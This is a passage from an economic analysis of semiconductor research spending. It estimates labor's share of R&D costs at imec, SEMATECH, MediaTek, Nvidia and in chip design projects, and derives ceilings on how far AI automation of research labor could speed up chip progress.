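Some partners contribute goods or services instead of cash. Imec recorded €119.3 million of this in-kind income in 2025. It also records in-kind costs, apparently under services, but doesn't say what they consist of. Lent equipment and engineers' time are obvious possibilities. If these costs equaled the income and consisted entirely of engineers' time, labor's share would be 49% instead of 38%.

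Other contributions may not appear in the accounts. Imec and ASML run a joint laboratory in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, where chipmakers can try out a prototype of ASML's High-NA scanner. Such a scanner is projected to cost $350 million, more than imec spent on all its new assets in 2025. If imec used one that was missing from its accounts, including it would add about €60 million a year to its costs for five years and lower the labor share to 36%.

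Counting visiting engineers would raise imec's labor share. Imec says it brings together more than 6,500 experts, nearly 3,000 more than it has on its payroll. The others presumably include doctoral students, university researchers and engineers whose employers send them to Leuven. If each of them cost as much as an imec employee and imec's accounts included none of that cost, the labor share would be 53%. This is an upper limit, because imec already pays for scholarships and temporary staff.

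Imec also does research on software, health and other fields that probably need fewer wafers than process research, which raises its labor share. But it also runs IC-Link, a service that helps companies get their chips designed and manufactured. If imec buys finished wafers for these customers, its budget includes some production costs, and the labor share of its research is higher than the accounts suggest.

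### NanoIC

Much of imec's expansion is for NanoIC, a pilot line for manufacturing processes beyond 2nm. A pilot line is a small production line where companies can test new processes, machines and chip designs before mass production. The European Commission's *EU invests €700 million in newly opened NanoIC* (2026) puts the total investment at €2.5 billion. The EU is paying €700 million, national and regional governments another €700 million, and ASML and other companies the remaining €1.1 billion.

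The EU money comes through the Chips Joint Undertaking (Chips JU), which funds chip research together with European governments. *Appendix 2* (2023) of its call for proposals provisionally assigned €200 million to buying tools, €460 million to setting up the line and developing processes, and €40 million to operating it. The grant for setup and process development later came to €448 million, according to the *NanoIC Pilot Line* page of Tyndall National Institute, one of imec's partners in the project. The call limited the operating grant to €40 million, so if the EU total is still €700 million, at least €212 million must be for tools.

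Flanders planned to pay only for tools and buildings. The Flemish Government's *Ternota aan de Vlaamse Regering* (2023), a budget note, set aside up to €750 million: €450 million for tools and €300 million for a new cleanroom and its facilities. A company owned jointly by Flanders and imec would buy both and lease them to imec. Imec includes this company in its consolidated accounts, so the rent should cancel out in those accounts and the company's tools should count as imec's own.

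The table uses these plans to estimate roughly how the public money is split. Semiconductor Digest attributes all €1.4 billion of it to EU programs and Flanders. The estimate assumes that Flanders pays €700 million and keeps the planned ratio of tools to buildings. Amounts are in millions of euros.

| Use | EU | Flanders | Share of public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 212 | 420 | 45% |
| Cleanroom and facilities | – | 280 | 20% |
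| Setup and process development | 448 | – | 32% |
| Operation | 40 | – | 3% |

Labor can't account for much more than 35% of this public money, even if setup, process development and operation consist entirely of pay. Its share is probably far smaller. Pay makes up 42% of imec's costs other than depreciation, write-offs and provisions, and if the same proportion applies to setup, process development and operation, labor would account for about 15% of the public money. But these estimates cover the period in which NanoIC is buying its equipment. Labor's share of the total cost will grow once the tools are in place, because imec will have to keep paying the engineers who use them.

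The EU's contribution alone would give a misleading impression of how a pilot line's budget is split, because governments can divide the costs among themselves as they like. Tools make up 29% of the EU's planned spending on NanoIC, but Flanders had planned to spend more than twice as much as the EU on those tools. On another pilot line, for chips made from materials such as silicon carbide, tools make up 56% of the EU's planned spending.

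The Commission gives only the total for the companies' €1.1 billion. Some of it is probably equipment. Imec plans to install almost 100 tools for NanoIC, and its agreement with ASML covers ASML's whole product range, including a High-NA scanner. At the projected price, that scanner alone would use up nearly half of the public money for tools. ZEISS, which makes the optics for ASML's scanners, is also investing in the line.

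When the NanoIC pilot line opened in February 2026, construction of another 4,000 square meters of cleanroom was due to begin soon, according to ITPro's *EU inaugurates NanoIC facility for next-generation chips*.

The Chips JU will own half of the tools it buys jointly with its partners. If imec's accounts leave out that half, they will understate the cost of the equipment its engineers use.

### SEMATECH

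SEMATECH was an American consortium that spent more on outside research contracts than on its own staff. Fourteen chip and computer companies joined it after Japanese competitors took much of their market. From 1988 the federal government contributed about $100 million a year, and the companies had to pay at least half the costs.

The SEMATECH consortium spent $990 million between 1988 and 1992, including the amount budgeted for 1992, according to the General Accounting Office's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). Outside research took $371 million, or 37%, and building and running SEMATECH's own facilities took $349 million, or 35%. The remaining 28% covered salaries, purchased services and other expenses.

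The salaries of SEMATECH's own employees were therefore at most 28% of its spending, but the contracts also paid for engineers at other organizations. Many of the contracts went to equipment makers. The largest program, at $145 million, mainly funded two companies developing lithography machines.

If labor made up 57% of the outside research, as it did at US chip machinery makers in 2022, it accounted for another $211 million. Labor's total share was then 35% to 49%, depending on whether salaries were half or all of the remaining 28%. This range is rough because the 57% comes from a survey taken three decades later, and the cost of running the facilities may include some pay.

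SEMATECH also borrowed researchers and managers from its member companies, typically for two years, GAO reported in 1991. GAO's *Assessment of the Financial Audit for SEMATECH's Activities in 1991* (1992) describes a survey of members on whether they had charged these employees' pay and benefits to government contracts. The question suggests that members paid at least some of the cost themselves. If they did so on top of their contributions, SEMATECH's budget understated its use of labor, as imec's probably does.

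### CEA-Leti and the American centers

CEA-Leti, a French public research institute, hosts the FAMES pilot line, which develops chips with a thin insulating layer under the transistors to reduce current leakage. The line is to receive €830 million, half from the Chips JU and half from the participating countries. This total doesn't separate spending on engineers from spending on tools.

The US government also announced its plans for the National Semiconductor Technology Center mainly as headline totals. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed spending about $825 million on one of the national center's main facilities, an EUV lithography center at Albany NanoTech, a research complex in New York State. But in August 2025 the department said it would take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit set up to run the national center, so the original budget is no longer a reliable guide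 to what the national center will spend.

### How sharing a line changes the split

Companies that share a research line can divide the cost of its tools, but each still needs its own engineers. Labor therefore makes up a larger share of what each company spends.

Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on engineers, $40 million on wafers and other materials, and $60 million on tools and a cleanroom. It could save money by sharing with nine similar companies. The table gives its yearly costs in millions of dollars.

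| Arrangement | Engineers | Materials | Tools and cleanroom | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own line | 50 | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Shared tools, own experiments | 50 | 40 | 6 | 52% |
| Shared tools and experiments | 50 | 4 | 6 | 83% |

The company's engineers do the same amount of work in all three cases. The calculation assumes that one set of tools can process everyone's wafers. If the tools are already busy, ten companies with separate experiments need more tools, and much of the saving disappears. Shared experiments avoid this problem because all ten companies learn from the same wafers.

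Real consortia probably fall between the last two cases. Imec concentrates on early and intermediate research, where the cost and risk are too great for a single company. Competitors can share the results of testing a new machine or material, but they have good reason to keep their final manufacturing recipes secret. They also have to make those recipes work in their own fabs. Sharing therefore saves less money in the last stage of process research, where companies such as TSMC run their own experiments.

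SEMATECH shows how large the saving can be. Each member contributed an average of about $7 million a year to a program that spent nearly $200 million a year. One member, the computer maker NCR, told GAO that it had introduced new manufacturing technology 9 to 12 months sooner as a result.

But shared experiments can replace a company's own only if they cover what the company needs to learn. Harris and LSI Logic told GAO they had gained less than they expected. Both had wanted help cutting costs and raising yields (the fraction of chips that work), while SEMATECH had turned to developing new equipment with suppliers. LSI Logic left in 1992. GAO concluded from SEMATECH's experience that companies should lead such consortia and pay at least half of the costs, because they know best what research they need.

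Company accounts don't clearly show how much of its research a firm shares, because payments to a consortium usually count as outside services. This hardly matters for TSMC. Imec, which has more than 600 industry partners, had revenue of €846 million in 2025, excluding public funding. Even if TSMC had provided a tenth of that, the payment would have been a little over 1% of TSMC's research budget. Counting 38% of the payment as labor would raise TSMC's labor share by about half a percentage point. The effect could be much larger for a small supplier that does most of its experiments at imec.

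Public funding also keeps some costs out of company budgets. Imec's revenue from customers covered about three-quarters of its operating costs in 2025. Under the Chips JU's rules, large companies can use the NanoIC line at market prices or at cost plus a reasonable margin, while universities, start-ups and other small companies can pay less. A total for the industry's research spending has to include the part that governments pay, but adding imec's whole budget to its partners' budgets would count the partners' payments twice.

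## What designing a chip costs: engineers, software, masks and prototypes

Designing a fairly large 2nm chip costs about $725 million, according to an estimate by the consulting firm International Business Strategies (IBS). Shilov reported in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that software development accounts for $314 million of this (43%) and verification, which checks that a design does what it should, for $154 million (21%). The other $257 million covers everything else, presumably including the chip's architecture, the layout of its transistors and wires, licensed circuit designs and prototypes.

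Software here presumably means programs that engineers write to run on the chip, so most of its cost should be pay. The other categories are harder to interpret because each covers a task that can involve pay, software licenses, computing and physical inputs. But even if the whole $257 million were spent on masks and wafers, they would make up only 35% of the total.

### Why the IBS figures are high

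The estimate describes an unusually expensive project. According to Shilov, it assumes that the company owns no earlier designs and must develop everything itself. In practice, start-ups license whatever they can, and large companies reuse circuits and code that already work. In *The EDA Primer*, an introduction to chip-design software, Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) say that only 20% to 30% of the code describing a modern processor's circuits is usually new and written in-house. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* also describes the IBS figures as maximum costs.

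Actual projects can cost much less than the usual estimates. In 2022, SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* called the design costs in a chart credited to IDC and McKinsey far too high. Start-ups that SemiAnalysis had worked with had created 7nm chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software and tape-out, or 20% to 30% of the $249 million usually quoted.

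Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* suggests another explanation, that the $725 million covers a family of chips. Apple, for example, had nine chips on TSMC's 3nm processes. This reading would change both the split and the cost per chip, because each design needs its own masks. At about $40 million per mask set, nine sets would cost $360 million, or 62% of the $581 million usually quoted for 3nm. That estimate can't plausibly cover nine chips, but it could cover two or three.

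### Mask sets and prototype wafers

The table compares design costs with the price of one mask set. The design costs come from VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022), which repeats figures that executives of the chip designer Marvell showed to analysts. The 2nm figure is within $1 million of the IBS estimate, so all the design costs probably come from IBS. The mask prices are rough 2022 figures from SemiAnalysis.

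| Generation | Design cost | One mask set | Masks as a share of design cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | $43 million | over $1 million | over 2% |
| 7nm | $249 million | over $10 million | over 4% |
| 5nm | $449 million | – | – |
| 3nm | $581 million | about $40 million | about 7% |
| 2nm | $724 million | – | – |

Design costs rose nearly fourteenfold between 28nm and 3nm, while mask prices rose up to fortyfold. Design costs rose partly because chip complexity has grown faster than engineers' productivity. Wong and colleagues put the growth in complexity at roughly 50% a year and in productivity at about 20%. If both figures are right, the engineering effort per chip grows by 25% a year and doubles about every three years.

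The $40 million price for a 3nm mask set was a forecast. For a set of 80 to 100 masks, it works out to $400,000 to $500,000 per mask. A 2nm set may well cost more because it includes more EUV masks, but no firm price is public. Wong and colleagues say only that an advanced set costs tens of millions of dollars.

Prototype wafers cost far less than masks. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) cites a Taiwanese press report that a 2nm wafer costs $30,000. At that price, a standard batch of 25 wafers costs $750,000, less than 2% of the price of the masks. Foundries charge extra for urgent batches, and the company also has to package and test the chips, but even at three times the price, the wafers would cost only about $2.3 million.

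Companies can save on masks for small test chips by sharing a wafer with other customers, an arrangement called a shuttle. If ten customers split the cost of a $40 million mask set equally, each would pay $4 million. A shuttle works for testing a new circuit but not for manufacturing a large chip in volume.

### A budget with two tape-outs

Few custom chips are free of flaws the first time, so a realistic budget allows for at least two tape-outs. In a hypothetical budget for a 2nm chip, a company spends $200 million on engineers and $50 million on design software, licensed circuits and computing. The $200 million would pay about 235 people for two and a half years at $340,000 a year each, the average for US chipmakers' research staff in 2021. The $250 million total is far below the IBS estimate but well above the start-ups' costs at 7nm.

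The table assumes $40 million for a full mask set and one batch of wafers per tape-out. In the middle case, the second tape-out replaces only some of the masks, at a quarter of the price of a full set. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Type of cost | One tape-out | Two, with some new masks | Two, with all new masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Software, licenses and computing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
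| Masks | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Wafers | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **291** | **302** | **332** |
| Masks and wafers | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Labor | 69% | 66% | 60% |

If a 2nm mask set cost $60 million instead, masks and wafers would take up a third of the budget with two full sets.

Smaller projects spend a larger fraction of their budgets on masks, because a simple chip needs about as many masks as a complex one made on the same process. Two full mask sets and their wafers would take up 11% of a $725 million budget. A start-up with $50 million to $75 million for a 7nm chip would spend 27% to 40% of it on two mask sets at $10 million each, not counting wafers.

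### What a failed tape-out costs

Companies call a repeated tape-out a respin. Its cost depends on where the flaw is. If engineers can fix it by rerouting a few wires, they need new masks only for some of the wiring layers. They often prepare for this by scattering spare circuits across the chip. Before ordering masks, they can also test the repair on an existing chip by altering its connections with a focused ion beam. If rerouting can't fix the flaw, they have to repeat much of the design and verification work and usually buy a full mask set.

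Wong and colleagues say the first chips typically arrive eight to 12 weeks after tape-out, but elsewhere they say fabrication takes three to four months. The longer estimate fits better with the 120 days that a 2nm wafer usually spends in the fab. Paying for priority saves several weeks. A full respin also requires finding the flaw, correcting the design and making new masks, so five months is a reasonable guess for the whole process.

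In the example, pay comes to $6.7 million a month, so keeping the whole team on the project for five more months would cost $33 million. New masks and wafers would add $41 million, for a total of $74 million. In practice, the project would spend less on pay, because some engineers could start on the next chip while they waited.

Intel first switched on its Ice Lake server chip in December 2018 but launched it only in April 2021, after six revisions, according to SemiAnalysis. Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, had gone through 12 versions by mid-2022, two years after Intel first switched it on, and still wasn't ready for volume production. SemiAnalysis blamed both delays mainly on weak verification. It thought Intel sold enough chips to afford the extra masks, but that the delays were much more damaging.

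Nvidia has even less reason to worry about the price of masks. Its revenue was $81.6 billion in the quarter to April 2026 (Nvidia, 2026), or about $40 million an hour. But a single respin could use up a start-up's remaining money.

### Why companies check so much before making masks

Verification takes up to 70% of the effort in a chip project, according to Wong and colleagues. The IBS estimate is much lower, at 21%, partly because software makes up so much of its total. Without software, verification's share rises to 37%.

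Engineers check a design mainly by simulating it. They define which inputs are legal, and a program generates millions of random combinations and compares the design's results with those of a reference model. Most of the planned tests go quickly, but the last 10% can take weeks because engineers have to work out how to trigger rare combinations of events. They can also prove mathematically that a circuit never breaks a given rule. These proofs cover every possible input, but the software can't handle some large circuits, so companies use both methods.

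The hypothetical chip shows why the effort is worthwhile. Suppose each month of delay costs the company $50 million in lost profit. A five-month respin would then cost $324 million instead of $74 million. Spending another $6.7 million, a month's pay for the whole team, on extra engineers who check the design without delaying the tape-out would pay off if it lowered the chance of a respin by just over two percentage points.

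If the company instead postponed the tape-out by a month to give its existing team more time, the checks would cost $57 million including lost profit, and they would have to lower the chance of a respin by more than 17 percentage points to be worthwhile. Companies in a hurry therefore do better to hire more verification engineers than to extend the schedule. This fits the job market Wong and colleagues describe, in which verification engineers are the fastest-growing group in chip development and companies can't hire them fast enough.

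### MediaTek's accounts

MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that designs phone chips and owns no fabs, itemizes its research spending much as TSMC does. The table shows the 2022 figures, in billions of New Taiwan dollars, from MediaTek's parent-company accounts (*第4季 個體財務報告*).

| Type of cost | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 51.9 | 63% |
| Design and experiments | 10.3 | 12% |
| Depreciation | 5.0 | 6% |
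| Amortization | 3.3 | 4% |
| Services | 3.2 | 4% |
| Technology royalties | 2.4 | 3% |
| Other | 6.4 | 8% |
| **Total** | **82.4** | |

Labor's share is about 67% when benefits are included. The pay line matches salaries, bonuses and directors' fees in another schedule, which lists a further NT$3.9 billion for insurance, pensions and other benefits outside production. Research accounted for 89% of pay in the departments concerned, so about NT$3.5 billion of these benefits belongs to research.

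MediaTek doesn't explain what "design and experiments" includes. The line probably covers masks and prototype wafers, and perhaps some design software. If masks and wafers made up the whole line, they would be 12% of the budget, slightly less than in the hypothetical project with one tape-out. A lower share makes sense because MediaTek also designs chips for older processes with cheaper masks. Amortization probably covers purchased software and circuit designs, which MediaTek writes off over several years.

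These accounts cover only about 70% of the group's research spending, which was NT$116.8 billion in 2022, according to MediaTek's *2024聯發科技永續報告書*. If labor made up 50% to 90% of the remaining spending, its share for the whole group would be 62% to 74%.

TSMC's labor share was 38% in the same year. This comparison is more useful than the one with US chipmakers because both companies are based in Taiwan. MediaTek still pays more, though. Its parent company spent an average of NT$5.3 million per employee in 2022, compared with about NT$3.0 million at TSMC in 2023. If MediaTek had spent TSMC's average per employee, its labor share would have been about 53%.

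Higher pay therefore explains at most about half of the 29-point gap. The effect is probably smaller, because TSMC's average includes factory workers and covers a year of poor bonuses. Most of the gap must come from differences in the work. Consumables, depreciation and repairs made up 51% of TSMC's research spending in 2022, while depreciation, together with design and experiments, made up only 19% of MediaTek's.

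### Nvidia and the cost of computing

Nvidia's research expenses rose by 43% to $18.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Nvidia doesn't itemize this spending, but its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2026) attributes the increase to a 29% rise in pay and benefits and a 79% rise in "compute and infrastructure".

These growth rates allow a rough estimate of the split. If pay (P) and computing (C) were the only two costs, their amounts in the previous year, in billions of dollars, would have to satisfy two equations:

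P + C = 12.9

0.29P + 0.79C = 5.6

The calculation gives about $9.2 billion for pay and $3.7 billion for computing. A year later, pay would be $11.9 billion (64% of the total) and computing $6.6 billion (36%).

Nvidia has other research costs too, including prototypes. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* (2026) names "engineering development materials" for new products as one reason why operating expenses rose in the last quarter of the year. Suppose such costs were a tenth of the research budget in the previous year. The result then depends on how fast they grew:

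| Growth in other costs | Pay | Computing | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Same as the whole budget | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| Doubled | 68% | 18% | 14% |

The estimate is too sensitive to give a precise labor share, but computing is the largest cost after pay in all three cases.

Stock awards are a large part of the pay. They made up $4.7 billion, or 25%, of Nvidia's research expenses, according to Nvidia's *Stock-Based Compensation* (2026), compared with 10% for US chipmakers as a whole in 2022. Leaving them out would lower the labor share in the two-cost calculation from 64% to 52%.

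Much of the computing probably has little to do with designing chips, since Nvidia also develops AI models, driving systems and other software. In November 2025, Nvidia reported $26.0 billion in multi-year agreements for cloud services, more than double the amount three months earlier. The agreements support both its research and DGX Cloud, a computing service it offers to customers.

Ordinary chip simulation is cheap for its scale. A full round of tests on a complex chip can take thousands of core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour). At an assumed five cents per core-hour, a round of 10,000 core-hours costs $500, about a third of the cost of an engineer for one working day. A company would have to run more than 100 such rounds every day for two and a half years to spend the $50 million that the hypothetical project budgets for software, licenses and computing.

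That price excludes the simulation software, which companies license from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens, and the storage for several petabytes of data. It also excludes emulators, which are large machines that use reprogrammable chips to imitate the new design. Emulators run about 1,000 times faster than simulation on an ordinary processor, so programmers can start up an operating system on the design months before the first chip arrives. The cost of emulators and servers appears under depreciation if the company buys them and under services if it rents them.

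Computing was probably not MediaTek's largest cost after pay in 2022. Total depreciation, which covers buildings and laboratory equipment as well as computers, was half as large as spending on design and experiments, though rented servers and software licenses could be in other lines. Masks and prototypes may therefore still cost more than computing at companies that design chips but don't train large AI models. This could change as these companies use more AI in design, because AI systems that do engineers' work need computing too.

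Nvidia's first annual figures under the new US disclosure rule should appear in early 2028, but they may not show how much it spends on rented computing.

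## How far automating only the labor share could go

TSMC's parent company spent 41% of its 2025 research spending on the people doing the research. Suppose AI did all of their work instantly and at no cost, while every other part of the research took as much effort as before. By a simple estimate from Amdahl's law, a project that now takes 100 units of effort would take 59, so the company could finish 100/59, or about 1.69, times as many projects.

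For any labor share s, this simple ceiling is 1/(1 − s). The table shows the ceiling for the labor shares from the company accounts, the imec report and the US survey.

| Organization | Labor share | Simple ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Imec, 2025 | 38% | 1.61 |
| TSMC, 2025 | 41% | 1.69 |
| US chip machinery makers, 2021 | 58% | 2.38 |
| US chipmakers, 2021 | 66% | 2.94 |

AI that made labor ten times as productive would achieve most of this gain. TSMC's project would then take 59 units plus a tenth of 41, or 63.1 in total, so the company would finish 1.58 times as many projects. Any further improvement in the AI could raise that multiple by at most 0.11.

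These ceilings assume AI replaces everyone on the research payroll. If it replaced everyone except technicians, the ceiling would be 2.3 to 2.5 for US chipmakers and 1.5 to 1.7 for machinery makers.

The ceiling could also be higher, because some of the other spending pays for desk work at other companies. Physical inputs account for 16% to 35% of US chipmakers' research spending. If AI eliminated the rest, including software licenses and outside services, the ceiling would be a factor of 2.9 to 6.3.

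### Substitution between engineers and experiments

The simple ceiling rests on an unstated assumption about how well engineers can replace experiments. Suppose each batch of wafers needs a fixed amount of analysis and any more is useless. If engineering labor were free, TSMC would save money but learn nothing more from the same wafers and tools. At the other extreme, if engineers could work out the result of any experiment without running it, a shortage of wafers wouldn't limit them at all.

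The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where research lies between these extremes. If σ is 0.5 and engineers become 10% cheaper relative to wafers, a company that wants the most research for its money will use about 5% more engineering time per wafer. If σ is 0, the company won't change the mix.

The usual formula assumes that σ stays the same however much the mix changes. Let L be the amount of labor, K the amount of everything else and Y the research done per year, each as a multiple of its present level. Then, for σ below 1:

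(1/Y)^a = s × (1/L)^a + (1 − s) × (1/K)^a, where a = (1 − σ)/σ

At present L, K and Y all equal 1, so both sides of the equation equal 1. If σ is 0.5, a is 1 and the powers disappear. The left side, 1/Y, is then the time a project takes, and the right side is the time for labor plus the time for everything else. This is Amdahl's law, so the simple ceiling is the special case in which σ is 0.5.

To find the ceiling for other values of σ, let L grow without limit while K stays at 1. The labor term shrinks to nothing, which leaves (1/Y)^a = 1 − s. Solving for Y gives:

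Highest possible Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With TSMC's labor share of 41%, the ceiling is 1.14 if σ is 0.2, 1.69 if σ is 0.5 and 8.25 if σ is 0.8. The ceiling depends even more on σ when the labor share is higher. For US chipmakers, whose labor share is 66%, the ceilings at the same values of σ are 1.31, 2.94 and 75.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derived the same formula for a whole economy. They call the tasks that AI can't do "weak links", because output depends on them however well the other tasks are done. In one example, AI becomes infinitely productive at a third of all work, measured by cost, which raises total output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3.

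Research has no ceiling if σ is 1 or more. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = L^s × K^(1 − s). Each tenfold increase in labor then multiplies TSMC's research by about 2.6, no matter how much labor it already has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on rapid technological change, uses this formula with a labor share of 70%, so a tenfold increase in labor multiplies research by 5.

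The next table shows how much research TSMC would do with more labor but the same wafers and tools, as a multiple of the present amount.

| Amount of labor | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 1.14 | 1.58 | 2.21 | 2.57 |
| 100 times | 1.14 | 1.68 | 3.73 | 6.61 |
| Unlimited | 1.14 | 1.69 | 8.25 | No ceiling |

Doubling labor gives nearly the same result for the three higher values of σ, so a company that had never done more than double its staff could hardly tell whether its ceiling was 1.69 or 8.25, or whether it had a ceiling at all.

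Reaching a high ceiling also takes an enormous amount of labor. If σ is 0.8, a hundred times as much labor gets TSMC less than halfway to its ceiling of 8.25, and a million times as much gets it only to about 7.6.

### Why the formula uses cost shares

The formula uses the labor share, s, to measure how much research depends on labor. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain when this works. If a company learned more from its last $1 million of engineering than from its last $1 million of wafers, it would do better to hire more engineers and buy fewer wafers. At the best mix, the last dollar spent on either buys the same amount of research. If doubling all inputs also doubles the research, a 1% increase in labor from that mix raises research by s percent.

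The formula can mislead when a lab's spending is badly balanced. If one engineer ran an entire fab, pay would be a tiny fraction of the budget, so the formula would predict almost no gain from hiring more engineers, although they would obviously help. Real companies are unlikely to be so far from the best mix, but even a well-run company can only set its budget by what it believes engineers and wafers will contribute, and it may be wrong.

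TSMC's bonuses make it unclear which labor share to use. Because the bonus pool depends on profit, hiring an engineer may mostly reduce everyone else's bonus instead of adding to the total. If TSMC considers only salary and benefits when hiring, the right labor share is the one without bonuses, 22%, and the simple ceiling falls to 1.28. But competition for staff limits how far TSMC can dilute its bonuses, so the best figure is probably between 22% and 41%.

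### Estimates of σ

Most estimates of σ measure how easily machines can replace workers in ordinary production. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of earlier studies that argues for an average of 0.3, and two more recent papers that give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. For TSMC, a σ between 0.3 and 0.7 implies a ceiling between 1.25 and 3.4.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a different study with a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ, which would put TSMC's ceiling between 1.5 and 34. The upper end is so high because the exponent in the formula, σ/(1 − σ), rises steeply as σ approaches 1.

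Research may differ from ordinary production. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research, where experiments need computing power instead of wafers. Their 27 observations covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They checked how much more computing power the labs used per employee as it became cheaper relative to staff.

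Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on how they counted experiments. When they counted total computing, σ was 2.58, so there was no ceiling. When they adjusted for the growing size of the labs' largest models, in effect counting how many large experiments a lab could run, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The data were also weak. For example, they had to assume that every lab's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

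A chip company can likewise count all of its test wafers, or only complete experiments on its newest process. Those experiments tend to need more masks and steps with each generation. The second count is probably better for process research, because wafers made on an old process provide little evidence about whether a 2nm memory cell will work.

TSMC's accounts allow a crude version of the same test. Between 2023 and 2025, as engineers became much more expensive, its research spending on everything except pay fell by about 2% per employee. TSMC therefore didn't replace engineers with wafers or tools, which suggests that σ is close to zero. But two years is a short time to reorganize research, and if new hires mostly dilute the bonus pool, hiring an engineer may not have become much more expensive for TSMC.

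Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the usual estimates of σ are too low for AI research. Three of his reasons could also apply to chips:

- Many studies cover cases in which the ratio of workers to machines changed only about twofold. Applying their results to a thousandfold increase in labor is mostly guesswork.
- Companies can reorganize over time. If a factory suddenly doubles its staff, the new workers get in each other's way, but later the factory can change its methods to make better use of them.
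- The studies measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers on what would happen if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best researcher. Their median guess was that progress would be six times faster.

The survey result would be hard to reconcile with a low σ. For better engineers to speed up TSMC's research sixfold with the same wafers and tools, σ would have to be at least 0.77. Davidson thinks σ for AI research is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. At the bottom of that range, better engineers could speed up TSMC's research at most 14-fold.

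Davidson's argument applies only in part to chips. He finds a low ceiling on the gains from automating labor alone implausible, largely because AI researchers could do so much with the same computers, such as running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early. Engineers can do something similar with short loops, but they can't get results sooner by making a wafer smaller.

A better estimate would require asking or testing chip companies directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI labs how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. For a company like TSMC, doubling the researchers would increase progress by 26% if σ were 0.5 and 33% if it were 1, a difference probably too small for managers to judge. Asking about ten times as many engineers would separate the two cases better, but few managers would have any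 experience to base their answer on.

### Spending the savings on wafers and tools

If TSMC automated all its research labor and kept buying the same wafers and tools, it would save the 41% of its research budget that goes to pay. If it spent those savings on research instead, wafers, tools and other inputs would grow from 59% of the original budget to 100%, and TSMC could buy 1.69 times as many of them at the same prices.

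This multiplies every ceiling by another 1/(1 − s), so the formula becomes (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)). The table compares the two cases for TSMC, again with unlimited free labor.

| σ | Same wafers and tools | Savings spent on wafers and tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 2.87 |
| 0.8 | 8.25 | 14.0 |

Reaching 1.69 with the same wafers and tools requires engineers to make better use of each experiment. It is easier to believe that the company could reach 1.69 by spending the savings on more experiments of the same kind, provided it can buy what it needs.

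US chipmakers would gain far more from spending their savings, because two-thirds of their research money goes to labor. If σ is 0.5, their ceiling rises from 2.94 to 8.7. This figure applies to an average of design and process research, so it probably overstates the gain for a company that mostly develops processes.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derived an equivalent formula for a lab with a fixed budget. In his main example, AI becomes infinitely productive at work that takes up a third of the budget. If σ is 0.5, research goes 2.25 times as fast, or 1.44 times as fast if AI can do only half of that work.

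AI that does engineers' work also costs money to run. If it cost a tenth as much as the engineers it replaced, TSMC's gain from spending the savings would fall from 1.69 to 1.58 with fixed proportions, and from 2.87 to 1.93 if σ were 0.5. The gain falls more in the second case because a company that can replace experiments with labor would use much more labor, which would add a significant cost even at a tenth of the price.

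The calculation also assumes that prices don't change. Jones considers this a reasonable starting point because research is only about 3% of the economy. The assumption works well enough for electricity, because research labs buy only a tiny share of it. It fits advanced chipmaking tools less well, because a few chip manufacturers buy most of them and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Chad Jones, 2026) lists those machines as an example of a weak link.

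If every chipmaker tried to buy 70% more research tools at once, suppliers couldn't deliver them quickly. The suppliers would need more factory space, parts and trained staff, and the chipmakers would need new cleanrooms. Until then, the extra money would mostly raise prices. If wafers, tools and other inputs became 30% more expensive, TSMC could buy only 1.3 times as many as before, and its ceiling at a σ of 0.5 would be 2.2 instead of 2.87. If their prices rose by 69%, the savings would buy nothing extra.

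A large manufacturer can also get research tools by taking them from production. Research accounts for 6% of TSMC's depreciation, so 70% more research equipment would be about 4% of all its equipment, or somewhat more counting the production tools that researchers already use. TSMC would lose the revenue from the chips those tools could have made, but it wouldn't have to wait for ASML. Imec and Rapidus can't do this because neither has a large production line.

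### Expensive steps and slow steps

Labor's share of spending can differ a lot from its share of time, which is what Amdahl's law uses, because an expensive step isn't always slow.

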